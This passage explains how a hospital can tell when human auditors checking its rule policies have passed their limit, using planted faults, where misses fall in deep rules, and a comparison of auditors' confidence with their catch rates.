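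Another sign is that misses cluster in rules far down a list or deep in a tree. Each of these rules depends on all the tests above it, so the auditor has more to keep track of. Suppose the hospital has planted 25 faults in the upper halves of several policies and 25 in the lower halves, and an auditor misses two in the upper halves and eight in the lower. If depth made no difference, at least eight of the ten misses would fall in the lower halves only about 4% of the time. Tiredness could produce the same pattern, since people usually read the lower rules last. The hospital can separate the two explanations by having the auditors start at different points.

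Auditors may not notice that they have passed their limit. In the first robot experiment, people familiar with the notation were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The hospital can ask auditors to rate how sure they are of each verdict, then compare the ratings with their results on planted faults. If their confidence averages 90% with both 12 rules and 24 rules, but the share of planted faults they catch falls from 90% to 70%, they cannot reliably check the larger policy.
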